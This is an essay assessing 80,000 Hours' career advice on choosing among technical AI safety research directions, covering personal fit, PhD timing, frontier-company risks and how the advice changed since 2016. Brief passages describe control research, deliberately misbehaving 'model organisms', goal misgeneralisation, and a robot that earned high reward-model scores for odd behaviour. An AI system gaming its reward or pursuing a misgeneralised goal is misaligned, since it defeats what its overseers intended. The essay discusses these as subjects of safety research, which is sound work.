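# 80,000 Hours' advice on choosing among technical AI safety research agendas

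## Which research directions does 80,000 Hours present, and does it rank them?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good with their work. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the length of a typical career, 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year over 40 years. It publishes guides, a podcast and a job board, and says it had advised over 7,500 people one to one by early 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, it had received roughly £45 million by January 2026, including over £20 million from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the top world problem since 2016 and now concentrates on existential risks from advanced AI, meaning those that could end civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects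 (80,000 Hours, 2026).

80,000 Hours publishes career reviews, articles that each assess one career path, including its pros and cons, how to enter it and the sort of person who does well at it. 80,000 Hours describes its review of technical AI safety work, *AI safety technical research*, as the product of a "medium-depth investigation". The review covers the whole occupation, and only one part deals with research directions (or agendas), which are lines of technical work with their own problem and method.

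### The case for the field

80,000 Hours argues for a career in technical AI safety research much as it argues for working on a world problem. It says that the stakes are high, few people work on the problem, and more effort would probably help. The stakes come mainly from misalignment, which is when an AI system aims at things people do not want. A capable enough misaligned system might carry out plans that leave humanity with no say over its own future. Governments or other actors could also misuse a system that works as its makers intended.

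80,000 Hours considers the problem "moderately tractable, though we're highly uncertain". A useful technique has to keep an AI system competitive with less safe rivals and continue to work as systems improve, but the field is young and new directions keep emerging. 80,000 Hours concludes that technical research may be the highest-impact career for someone with good personal fit. Personal fit means how well someone would do in a role compared with other people and with their own other options.

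The head count is the most dated part of the case. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people worked on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% range of 76 to 536 full-time equivalents. In a discussion under *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the estimate's author called the definition strict because it excluded people still training for the field and 80,000 Hours' own staff.

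For 2025, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives about 600 full-time equivalents at 67 active organisations, above the top of the earlier range. The estimate is rough because its author made what the post calls an intuitive guess after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Several commenters thought it too low. One noticed that the author's revisions of past years had all gone upwards and inferred that the current figure was also too low, with the real number 50 to 100% higher, which would be about 900 to 1,200.

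80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives a similar estimate, with "probably around 1,000" people working on AI alignment and control. Todd, answering a reader of his newsletter, was confident that the figure for misalignment is "thousands rather than tens of thousands", though he may have been counting more than technical researchers. The technical field has therefore probably doubled since 2022, and may have tripled. The figure of 300 is out of date, but the field is still very small for a problem of the size 80,000 Hours describes, so the argument that it is neglected still holds.

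### Empirical and theoretical research

80,000 Hours places technical safety work on a spectrum, with empirical research at one end. Empirical research means running experiments on existing AI models. A researcher might design and run a test of whether a model behaves safely, then try ways to fix what goes wrong. The work involves a lot of programming, and companies, universities and nonprofits hire for it.

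Theoretical research, at the other end, is conceptual and mathematical work on how to make future AI systems safe. Theorists usually begin by looking for a property that a safe algorithm should have. They then either design an algorithm with that property, which does good only if industry adopts it, or find a way to check whether a given system has the property. Many spend much of their time proving theorems or building new mathematical frameworks. One example is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, on how to get an advanced AI system to report honestly what it believes.

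80,000 Hours also distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from research contributors, who mainly carry the research out. It thinks that lead roles probably do more good in general, but that personal fit matters more than the type of role. Contributor jobs in theoretical research are scarce outside universities, and the main nonprofit that offers them is the Alignment Research Center. Whichever kind of research they choose, most people first need career capital, meaning skills, credentials and contacts that make their later work more effective.

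### The eight approaches

80,000 Hours lists eight entries under the heading "Some exciting approaches to AI safety". The first is "scalably learning from human feedback", better known as scalable oversight, which covers ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily check. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their answers, and this stops working once the judge can no longer tell a good answer from a plausible one. Researchers therefore design and test procedures that help people judge answers they could not assess alone. In AI safety via debate, two systems argue against each other and a person decides which one won. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts and gets AI help with each, and the combined answers are used to train the next system. 80,000 Hours also mentions assistants that start out uncertain about people's goals and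 learn them by interacting with people.

Threat modelling involves working out what a dangerous system would look like and whether one already exists. Much of it consists of evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. As an example of testing capabilities, 80,000 Hours cites work on OpenAI's model GPT-4 by METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether leading AI systems could cause a catastrophe. For behaviour, it cites research by the AI company Anthropic into how large language models behave, and a paper on goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but then pursues the wrong thing in new circumstances. Some researchers also build "model organisms of misalignment", which are models they have deliberately made to misbehave so that they can study the fault.

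Control research aims to prevent powerful AI systems from causing harm even if they are unsafe. 80,000 Hours cites a blog post by the nonprofit Redwood Research as its example.

Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what happens inside an AI model. A neural network consists of enormous numbers of adjustable values that nobody set by hand, so its makers can observe what it does without knowing why. One paper on the list examines how AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, learns chess. Another looks for knowledge inside language models without using labelled examples. 80,000 Hours includes mechanistic interpretability in this direction and cites *Zoom In*, in which Chris Olah and colleagues try to explain a network by tracing small groups of connected units, called circuits.

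The list next has brief entries on anti-misuse and robustness research. Anti-misuse research tries to stop people from causing a catastrophe with AI, for instance by training models to be hard to use for dangerous purposes. 80,000 Hours cites no paper for it and says it overlaps heavily with the rest of the list. A network may behave well on familiar inputs but badly on new ones, and robustness research tries to make the good behaviour carry over. For this, 80,000 Hours cites one section of a survey of unsolved problems in the field.

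Cooperative AI researchers look for ways to prevent bad outcomes that may arise when AI systems interact with one another, or with people and institutions. Tests on a single model would miss this danger, because each system may seem safe on its own. 80,000 Hours gives *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, as its example. It adds that the direction seems particularly relevant to s-risks, or risks of suffering on a vast scale.

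The last direction 80,000 Hours presents is unified safety plans, which combine separate techniques into one account of how a developer could build an advanced system safely. Evan Hubinger has compared 11 such proposals. Holden Karnofsky has asked what developers could do if AI that transforms society arrives very soon. 80,000 Hours discloses in a note that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving.

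Some of the eight directions overlap. The problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows appears under both scalable oversight and interpretability, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats it theoretically. A newcomer who picks a direction from the list therefore still has to choose a method and a kind of job.

### A list of directions, a ranking of careers

80,000 Hours lists eight research directions, which it calls "just a few" of the approaches under way, and does not say which to prefer. It gives no scores, does not explain why it included some approaches and left out others, and attaches no meaning to the order. It names or links six works for interpretability and only one blogpost for control, but this difference does not indicate a preference. It also says that any practical solution must keep AI systems useful and keep working as those systems improve. These two conditions could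 have served as criteria for comparing the directions, but 80,000 Hours does not apply them to the entries.

80,000 Hours has ranked whole careers rather than research directions. A September 2025 version of its career reviews page ordered the top paths "roughly in terms of our take on their expected impact", holding personal fit fixed, and put technical safety research second, behind AI policy work. By June 2026, that ranking was gone. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* marks six paths as a "Key bottleneck", which do not include technical research, and then lists most of the others alphabetically.

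The missing label is only weak evidence that research has become less valuable, because the label seems to reflect a shortage of people at least as much as the value of the work. One of the six with the label is AI safety fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for the field. *Building the field of AI safety* says it is short of people because most of those with the right skills go into research or policy.

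Neither the old second-place ranking nor the new label indicates how much any single direction would reduce risk if capable people worked on it. A high ranking for technical research is a reason to consider the occupation, but it doesn't help someone choose between interpretability and robustness.

### Does an unranked list help anyone choose?

The obvious complaint is that the list tells someone who has already decided on technical research which directions exist, but very little about which to pick. The complaint is stronger in light of the older ranking, where 80,000 Hours warned of "a lot of variation within each path", so that the best openings in a lower-ranked path often beat most of those in a higher one. If so, choosing a direction within technical research could matter as much as choosing technical research over another career, yet 80,000 Hours has ranked only the careers.

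A possible reply is that the directions can't be honestly ranked. 80,000 Hours writes that people in the field "strongly disagree on what will or won't work". Somebody will probably think any direction a newcomer chooses is useless, and some of the disputes are about whether a strategy would increase the danger. An average score would hide that kind of dispute, because a direction that half the experts admire and half consider harmful would look mediocre, although neither half thinks it is.

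This is a good reason not to rank the directions, but a weaker one for saying so little about them. World problems and career paths are contested too, and 80,000 Hours has ranked both. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the organisation as saying that, to make those lists, it regularly surveys domain experts and generalist advisers who share its values, and puts one person in charge of gathering views and settling a position. It could survey researchers about directions in the same way and publish the spread of answers without ranking the directions. Even one sentence per direction on critics' objections would help. For now, readers have to find those objections elsewhere, partly in the podcast, and the review's guidance on choosing rests mostly on personal fit.

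### How dated is the page?

Parts of the career review are clearly out of date. Its salary section uses the median salary of software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020, $222,000, from data the author looked up in January 2022. This figure is not specific to safety researchers, and 80,000 Hours says it may be too low for AI roles. The review also uses GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and is several generations behind, as its example of a model METR evaluated and as the product OpenAI is known for. The opening still matches *New career review*, the version 80,000 Hours posted on the forum LessWrong when the review was new.

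80,000 Hours has updated other parts of the page. The recommended podcast episodes include recent ones, and the UK's AI Security Institute appears under the name it adopted in 2025. The page therefore mixes older and newer material, with few dates to show when each part was written.

The dated examples do limited harm to the list of directions. Evaluations are still a research direction even though the model in the example is old, but a reader who wants the current state of any of the eight directions will need newer papers than those provided. The directory of employers is less reliable. Its OpenAI entry lists a preparedness team and a governance team, while earlier passages count OpenAI among the companies with teams working on technical solutions and among the top three places to do empirical safety research. An applicant could not tell from the entry alone whether OpenAI has an alignment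 team to apply to. The directory also describes Ought as a machine learning lab that is building Elicit, an AI research assistant, but Elicit became a separate company in 2023, so anyone who used that entry to apply for a job there would contact the wrong organisation.

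## How does 80,000 Hours tell a person to choose?

Readers of the career review have no ranking of research directions to go by, so they have to choose mostly on personal fit. 80,000 Hours writes that someone's impact in a technical safety role is "likely primarily determined by your personal fit for the role". When discussing PhDs, it explains that the roles open to a person usually differ a lot both in how much good they would do and in how well they suit that person. If someone would achieve several times as much in one role as in another, fit will often matter more than newcomers' other worries, such as starting a few years late.

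This claim helps someone choose between roles, such as engineering and theory, or leading research and carrying it out. 80,000 Hours does not say that fit also matters more than how much a research direction would reduce risk if capable people worked on it, but a reader could easily apply the advice to directions too.

### The tests of fit

80,000 Hours suggests predicting fit by trying the work and asking people who know it. A complete beginner can start with some Python and courses in linear algebra, calculus and probability, then move on to deep learning and AI safety. People sometimes enjoy the work only once they are good at it, so 80,000 Hours advises practising for a while before giving up.

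People who are further along can use a rough test for each kind of role. For research engineers, Google DeepMind said it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. For software engineers, a hiring manager at Anthropic gave a similar test of whether someone could, in a few weeks of work, write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one.

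80,000 Hours says would-be theorists should ask whether they could have got into a top-10 PhD programme in maths or theoretical computer science if they had planned their undergraduate years around it. The Alignment Research Center, which was open to hiring people with no research background, looked for creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad knowledge of maths and computer science, and people who had already thought a lot about alignment. 80,000 Hours also suggests a trial that anyone can run at home, which is to read about a topic for 10 to 100 hours and then spend about as long trying to come up with new ideas on it.

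The vast majority of research leads have a PhD, so the test for that role is whether someone has or could get one. 80,000 Hours thinks getting into a top-20 machine learning programme probably takes something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference.

The tests are concrete, and several come from employers, but they only sort people into kinds of work. An engineer who can reproduce a paper in 300 hours could use that skill in most of the listed agendas, including interpretability, control, evaluations and robustness.

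### From first reading to job applications

One of 80,000 Hours' advisers, who has spoken with hundreds of people about careers in AI safety, published a fuller procedure in 2026. It begins with a couple of dozen hours of background reading, enough to discuss the main problems and a few possible solutions with a specialist for half an hour. By then the newcomer should have at least tentative views on how fast AI will progress, which problems are most pressing and which organisations have sensible plans.

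The next step is to read job adverts to find out which skills employers want, and then to try small projects, starting with ones that take only a weekend or a few evenings. These help people learn what they enjoy and can get better at. The adviser recommends publishing the results so that employers can see the work and other researchers can criticise it early. A person might send roughly 25% of their applications to dream jobs, 50% to jobs in their core focus and the rest to safer jobs where they can build skills outside AI safety for a year or so.

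This procedure gives more weight to an agenda's promise than the career review does, because it asks people to decide which problems and plans they believe in. But a couple of dozen hours of reading gives them little basis for deciding that when specialists with years of experience disagree. The adviser accepts that newcomers will rely on experts, and treats knowing whom to trust as a skill.

The adviser also thinks that driven people from many backgrounds could move into the field within three months. 80,000 Hours is more cautious in the career review, where it says building the skills could take several years. The adviser's main evidence is that almost everyone they advised who found work in the field had followed these steps. It is hard to judge how well the steps work without knowing how many people followed them and didn't find work.

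### Weighing fit against promise

A small calculation shows when fit should decide between two research directions. It is only an illustration, and 80,000 Hours does not use such a formula. Suppose that the value of a person's work equals the promise of the direction multiplied by the person's fit for it:

value = promise × fit

Direction A has a promise of 10, and the person's fit for it is 1. Direction B has a promise of 5, and the person's fit for it is 3. Multiplying promise by fit gives 10 for A and 15 for B, so the person should choose B even though A is twice as promising. Because the person is three times as good at B, A would be the better choice only if it were more than three times as promising, with a promise above 15.

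Choosing by fit works as long as a person's fit varies more between the directions than promise does, but it fails when one direction is far more promising than the other. It also fails when a direction does harm, because its promise is then negative and better fit increases the harm. At a promise of −5, someone with a fit of 1 does 5 units of harm and someone with a fit of 3 does 15.

The choice is harder when a direction is disputed. Suppose B's promise is equally likely to be 20 or −10. The average is still 5, so B still looks better than A, but the person's work would be worth either 60 or −30. A talented person therefore has more reason than a mediocre one to find out whether the critics of a direction are right.

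Sometimes a person's fit hardly varies between the options. 80,000 Hours made a similar point about causes in July 2026, when it stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the job board's manager considers the objection that some people's best opportunities lie outside AI, and replies that fit for a type of role usually doesn't depend on the cause, since every cause needs people in operations, strategy and communications. The board has always had a minimum standard of impact, and the manager accepts that this excludes some people's best personal options.

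That decision was about world problems, but the same reasoning applies to research directions. Many of the skills an engineer needs for evaluations are also useful for control. If the person's fit is 2 for both A and B, the values are 20 and 10, and the choice depends only on promise. In practice fit will differ somewhat, because a good supervisor or an absorbing problem can make someone much more productive. Still, most empirical directions share the skills that the tests measure.

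Personal fit is a good guide to what kind of work to do, since someone who is excellent at proofs and poor at programming could easily be three times as productive in theory as in experiments. It is a much weaker guide for choosing among research directions that use the same skills. To choose among those, a newcomer should first rule out any that seem likely to do harm, then judge how promising the rest are.

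### Does a PhD still make sense?

80,000 Hours also puts fit first when it discusses PhDs. It says the decision whether to do one "doesn't depend (much) on timelines", which are estimates of when AI that transforms society will arrive. It considers such AI plausible by the end of the 2030s, and a PhD takes four to six years. But it expects a well-suited path to add more impact than the delay takes away, and points out that nobody knows when such AI will arrive. Students can also do useful research during the degree, and drop out if the AI arrives sooner than expected.

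80,000 Hours has since moved its own dates forward. When it announced a new strategy in 2025, it said companies could plausibly develop AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) by 2030. In July 2026, it called transformative AI "quite plausible" within five years.

Some forecasters expect it much sooner. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved one of his median dates from late 2029 to mid-2028. The date is for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

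In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a more advanced milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At this milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

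A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033. As a made-up example, suppose a five-year PhD makes someone three times as productive afterwards, and each year of the degree is worth half a year in a job. If the person's work matters until the end of the 2030s, about 13 years from now, the PhD route produces the equivalent of 26.5 years of ordinary work, against 13 without it. If only the next five years matter, it produces 2.5 against 5. The two routes break even if the work matters for a little over six years.

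Timelines matter a great deal when they are about as short as a PhD, and 80,000 Hours' recent dates suggest they may be. The advice in the career review made sense when transformative AI was forecast for the end of the 2030s, but is now out of date. But forecasts that have moved this fast could move back, people may still have useful safety work to do after transformative AI arrives, and the option to drop out still has value. A PhD is therefore still reasonable if the research in its first two years would be worth doing for its own sake, but much less so if the student mainly wants the credential.

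80,000 Hours still supports some slow preparation. It advertises junior jobs in global health and animal welfare, mainly because people can build skills there that they could later use in AI. This is hard to reconcile with its description of an "all-hands-on-deck situation", unless those skills take only a year or two to build.

### What do the coding tests still measure?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Someone with a good coding agent could probably reproduce a typical paper in far less than a few hundred hours, and might learn little about their own ability from it. A newcomer can still use this test, but passing it is weaker evidence of ability than it was when employers proposed it.

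The best evidence on what employers want comes from MATS Research, which runs fellowships for people entering AI safety. In the last quarter of 2025 it held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years, and teams were moving towards agents that build whole features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones, because they noticed and corrected the AI's bad designs. Juniors often accepted the output and ended up with code that someone had to rewrite.

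Organisations expected to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years. They expected judgement to become more valuable, including research taste, which is the ability to pick promising questions and scope a project without constant guidance. Most still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

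Someone who chooses the contributor path because they do well on the coding tests may therefore be training for work that is about to shrink. In a better version of the test, people might use AI freely, then find the errors in the reproduction, explain which results they trust and choose the next experiment. That would come closer to measuring the skill employers described, though a beginner would find it harder to mark alone.

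MATS Research also found that the strongest hiring signal was a recommendation from a trusted researcher who had worked directly with the candidate, which counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Organisations rely on these recommendations because senior researchers can supervise only a few people each, which makes hiring juniors risky. A project that someone completes alone and posts online is weaker evidence for an employer. Some organisations added that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. If so, a weekend project can't show whether someone would make a good research lead, though it may help them find out whether they like the work.

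These findings are impressions from a small number of interviews, and MATS has an interest in concluding that fellowships are an important route to a job. When a commenter asked whether the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up, the MATS author said nobody had formally checked but they seemed to point in the right direction. The interviews are also a year old, and AI has improved a lot since then, so the shift away from junior execution work may come sooner than the interviewees expected.

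### The risk of doing harm

The negative numbers in the worked example represent the risk of doing harm, which 80,000 Hours introduces with the words "Most importantly" in its list of the career's downsides. The risk comes partly from research that backfires and partly from the jobs people take to gain experience. 80,000 Hours says the best way to learn empirical research is to work somewhere with both high-quality engineering and cutting-edge research, and that the top three companies for this are probably Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It adds that working at a leading AI company carries some risk of doing harm and refers readers to a separate career review.

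That review, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), draws on three surveys of people with relevant expertise and gives the recommendation "it's complicated". Roles in safety research, security and some kinds of governance may be among the best jobs for reducing risk, partly because staff get access to stronger models and more computing power. Most other roles mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems, so 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid them unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about its success. It also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway, since a company usually hires the person it expects to do the job best.

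The two reviews partly conflict. In the one on technical research, 80,000 Hours says that the best way to become a good machine learning engineer is to get a job as one, and that the best places are probably leading AI companies. Many of those jobs involve making models more powerful, and 80,000 Hours advises against that work in the other review. In a note there, it is wary of people taking a slightly harmful job for career capital and recommends looking hard for alternatives, but does not rule it out.

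Critics have accused 80,000 Hours of steering people towards these companies. The sharpest dispute came after several senior safety staff left OpenAI in spring 2024, complaining of a lack of support, and the company dissolved their team. OpenAI had reportedly not given the team the computing power it had publicly promised. 80,000 Hours describes how, until May of that year, OpenAI had also used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

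A few weeks later, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. Its author accepted that some people might do good work there, but thought this took unusual skill and a detailed understanding of the company, which a job board could not select for. Others argued that any listing looks like an endorsement, even with a disclaimer. One commenter doubted that the listing achieved anything, since a person who learns of OpenAI's vacancies only through 80,000 Hours is unlikely to make a difference to safety there.

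The job board's manager replied that they too had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise existential safety. 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, which the manager still thought valuable. 80,000 Hours did not consider a listing an endorsement of the employer. The critics then asked how it would recognise a job that was safety work in name only. The manager said they relied largely on the team's description of its work, and would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year or changed its stated goal. 80,000 Hours also rewrote the disclaimers.

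By then 80,000 Hours was revising its company review. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a forum post announcing the new version, Koehler (2024) explained that 80,000 Hours had decided on the update in May because events had made it more concerned about these companies. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* acknowledged that even people with similar views of the risks disagree about whether to work there. When 80,000 Hours later announced its YouTube channel, a commenter raised the complaint again, asking why the job board still had dozens of vacancies at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including some outside safety.

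The manager's reply reasonably defends listing particular roles, since securing a powerful model against theft is useful whoever owns it. It is less convincing on research roles, where the critics' point about labels is strong. A year is a long time to wait for evidence that a team does real safety work, especially for the person who spends that year working there. 80,000 Hours suggests ways to limit the danger, such as keeping friends outside the company and saving enough to quit. It also lists other places to work, including the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Redwood Research and university groups.

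Those alternatives have limits. According to MATS Research, people can't study how to build safety techniques into production systems from outside the leading companies. But those companies mostly fill jobs doing this work with their own engineers, so few newcomers could get one. A newcomer who wants to do research and has a comparable offer elsewhere is usually safer taking it.

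## How has the advice changed since 2016?

In 2016, the year 80,000 Hours first ranked AI as the top world problem, it described technical safety work mainly in terms of theory. *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* presented the main opportunity as research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics to keep an AI's actions and goals in line with human intentions, even if it became much more intelligent than people. It did not mention experiments on existing models, though computer science could include them. Funding for this research was well under $10 million a year. 80,000 Hours also published an AI safety syllabus in August 2016 and a career review of machine learning PhDs in June 2017.

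### From theory to engineering

The podcast introduced a more practical view of the work in March 2018. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is an interview with Leike, then a research scientist at DeepMind. He had done a mostly theoretical PhD and moved to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to continue with theory, but had since decided that empirical research was more valuable. Few people were doing it, and he found it easier to make progress that way.

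One of Leike's own projects shows why. He and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly showing people two video clips and asking which looked better. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the robot was trained to get high scores from it. By running the system, the researchers noticed that if people stopped giving feedback too early, the robot drifted into movements the network hadn't been trained on and sometimes got high scores for very odd behaviour.

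Leike's career advice was still conventional. He recommended a degree in computer science and mathematics, at least one published paper and then a machine learning PhD. His team wanted to hire more people with that training, but too few of them were also excited about safety. The main exception to this academic route was research engineering, which people could enter with very good coding skills and an understanding of machine learning. Leike also thought people worried too much about working on AI capabilities while they built their skills. 80,000 Hours is more cautious about this in its current career review.

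In November 2018, *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) presented a faster route. One guest, Daniel Ziegler, had left a PhD at Stanford after two weeks, partly because he had no research vision of his own that he thought would make a difference. He later spent about six weeks preparing for an interview with OpenAI's safety team and got the job. The other guest, Catherine Olsson, had left a neuroscience PhD and become an engineer at OpenAI and then Google Brain.

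Olsson wrote the accompanying guide, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). She said that some safety teams hired software engineers with no machine learning experience, and that the others mainly wanted people who could implement and debug known algorithms. She expected a good software engineer to need at least 200 hours of focused practice to learn this. Ziegler had read 20 to 30 papers with a housemate and rebuilt a handful of the main algorithms, spending 2 to 10 days on each. He was already a strong programmer whom Stanford had admitted without machine learning experience, so six weeks was probably close to the minimum. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added that the need for engineers seemed even greater, and that engineers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied.

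The two guests also discussed how to choose a research direction, in more detail than 80,000 Hours does in its current review. Olsson objected to treating AI safety as a single field, because decision theory, learning from human feedback and robustness required very different skills. Olsson therefore thought newcomers should first ask how they expected AI to develop and what would matter if it developed that way. Ziegler thought an engineer could rely partly on other people's judgement. He had compared several groups' approaches and joined the group whose approach he found most promising, so he didn't need to invent an agenda himself.

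Olsson then asked Ziegler which problem he thought it was the best approach to. He answered that companies and other actors would have strong incentives to deploy powerful systems that people could not easily oversee, so somebody had to work out how to specify what those systems should do. Her question is useful for anyone who relies on experts, since two experts may recommend different directions simply because they are worried about different problems.

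Olsson's written guide offers the simpler method of picking a subfield relevant to an organisation one wants to join. This is sensible preparation for a job interview, but it lets the employer choose the research direction.

### The PhD as the usual first step

Some years later, 80,000 Hours still had only a short career review of technical safety research and still called a machine learning PhD the usual first step. It told readers to aim for a few top centres, including DeepMind, OpenAI, Mila in Montreal and research groups at Oxford and Berkeley. One test of fit it suggested was whether the reader had a chance of getting into a top-five graduate school in machine learning.

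80,000 Hours reasoned that DeepMind and the academic centres offered a large share of the best positions and would probably require a PhD for research roles. A PhD also kept other careers open, such as AI policy. People who preferred engineering could skip it.

A reader commented that they had heard from a few people that the advice to get a PhD might hold less than it used to, most recently in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode with Leike. That episode was presumably later than the 2018 one, in which he recommended the degree. The reader also asked for more on the alternatives, and on what a person gives up by starting a PhD when powerful AI might arrive soon.

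### What changed between 2023 and 2026?

In 2023, Benjamin Hilton replaced the short text with the much longer career review that 80,000 Hours still uses. According to the organisation's *Author archive*, he was a research analyst at 80,000 Hours and had been a policy adviser in the British government. He based much of the review on a step-by-step guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith. Three people with experience in the field commented on the review, including his brother Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center.

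Hilton presented the PhD as one option among several. He still treated it as close to the default for research leads, but wrote that many roles did not require one and that future contributors could often learn more in an engineering job. He also added a list of research directions, which the short review had lacked. A comparison with the August 2026 text shows that 80,000 Hours has since edited that list and the directory of employers.

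| Part of the review | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | Seven | Eight, with control added |
| Threat modelling | Tests for dangerous capabilities and harmful behaviour | The same tests, plus "model organisms" |
| Group that evaluated GPT-4 | ARC Evals | METR, its new name |
| Heading of the directory | "Recommended organisations" | "Key organisations" |
| Additions to the directory | – | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, among others |
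| OpenAI teams in the directory | Safety and governance | Preparedness and governance |

The most important addition is control. Most of the older entries depend on making systems behave well or finding out whether they do, whereas control researchers assume that those efforts may have failed. Model organisms are useful for similar reasons, because researchers deliberately build faults into them and can then check whether a test or safeguard catches those faults. Engineers can do both kinds of work on existing models, so these additions continue the move towards experiments that began in 2018.

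The new heading, "Key organisations", sounds less like an endorsement, which fits the job board's position that a listing is not one. 80,000 Hours does not explain the new wording in the review. The 2023 directory also recommended blog posts by Leike, who by then co-led OpenAI's superalignment team. 80,000 Hours has removed that recommendation and the entry for the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.

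Much of the review stayed the same. In three years, 80,000 Hours added one direction and kept all seven original ones, mostly in the same words and with the same example papers. It also kept the tests of fit, the argument that timelines matter little for PhDs, and the warning that researchers strongly disagree about what will work. A direction's presence on the list is weak evidence that it is still promising, because 80,000 Hours may not have reconsidered it.

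### Governance moves above technical research

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its ranking of career paths and put technical safety research second. Several of its nine reasons concerned where an extra person could contribute most. Governance was the less developed field, the number of jobs was growing quickly, and governments seemed more ready to act than a few years earlier. AI companies were also resisting rules meant to reduce risk, so advocates of those rules might need more help.

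Other reasons concerned the limits of technical work. Even if researchers found a way to prevent misalignment, governments might have to make sure every developer used it. Policy could also address risks that alignment would not remove, such as misuse or a permanent totalitarian regime. It might give researchers more time if competition between companies became too intense.

80,000 Hours still called technical research "extremely valuable" and expected it to be the best option for many people with good personal fit. It did not argue that the work had become less useful. It also said the boundary between the two paths was blurry. Experts were increasingly excited about "technical AI governance", which uses technical expertise to shape policy, for example by developing norms for testing models for dangerous capabilities. That is a reason to think better of evaluations in particular, although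 80,000 Hours did not apply it to its list of directions.

80,000 Hours had already put AI policy and strategy first and technical safety research second in an older numbered list of ten "priority paths". If that numbering was meant as a ranking, the two paths have changed places more than once. A one-place difference between them gives a newcomer little reason to choose one over the other.

A later report makes a stronger case against prioritising technical research. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected projects in AI safety. He focused on policy advocacy, partly because technical research already had much more money and many grantmakers looking for gaps in it. Rethink Priorities' summary of the report cites quick estimates that work to get safety ideas adopted receives less than 10% as much funding as research.

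Dickens also thought that policy was more likely to succeed. He argued that researchers know they are nowhere near solving alignment, whereas nobody knows how hard it would be to pass good laws. He cited SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that passed the legislature and failed only because of a veto, as evidence that success might be close.

Dickens's conclusions support only part of the 2024 ranking. He thought policy research, like technical research, was less neglected than advocacy, and quoted an estimate that governance researchers outnumber advocates by three to one. Someone who left technical work to write policy papers would therefore still be in an area he considered less neglected. He also spent only three months on the report, had no background in policy and made no serious attempt to measure how much funding each area received. He narrowed his search before looking at technical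 projects in detail, so his report doesn't show that the best of them are worse than the best advocacy.

There is a good case for keeping technical work first, at least for people with the right skills. Governments can't require companies to use a safeguard that nobody has invented, and a legally required safety test is useful only if it detects the danger. Technical training also keeps more options open. 80,000 Hours notes in the career review that technical researchers may be able to move into governance, where few people have their training and industry experience. Policy specialists would probably find it harder to move into technical research.

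The case is weaker for slow research. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, a result that takes ten years to develop will come too late, while a law passed now might still help. The underfunded activities in the summary of Dickens's report include demonstrations for decision-makers based on evaluations of AI systems. Technical researchers would have to build many of these, so the argument for more advocacy also supports some kinds of technical work. It supports evaluations and model organisms most, because their results can show a politician what a system does.

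### The turn to advanced AI

80,000 Hours (2025) then announced that the whole organisation would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It did so because AGI seemed plausible much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and because people could still influence AI before laws and norms were settled. It also lacked the staff to cover AI properly while producing new material on everything else. It kept its older articles online but planned little or no new research into careers unrelated to AI.

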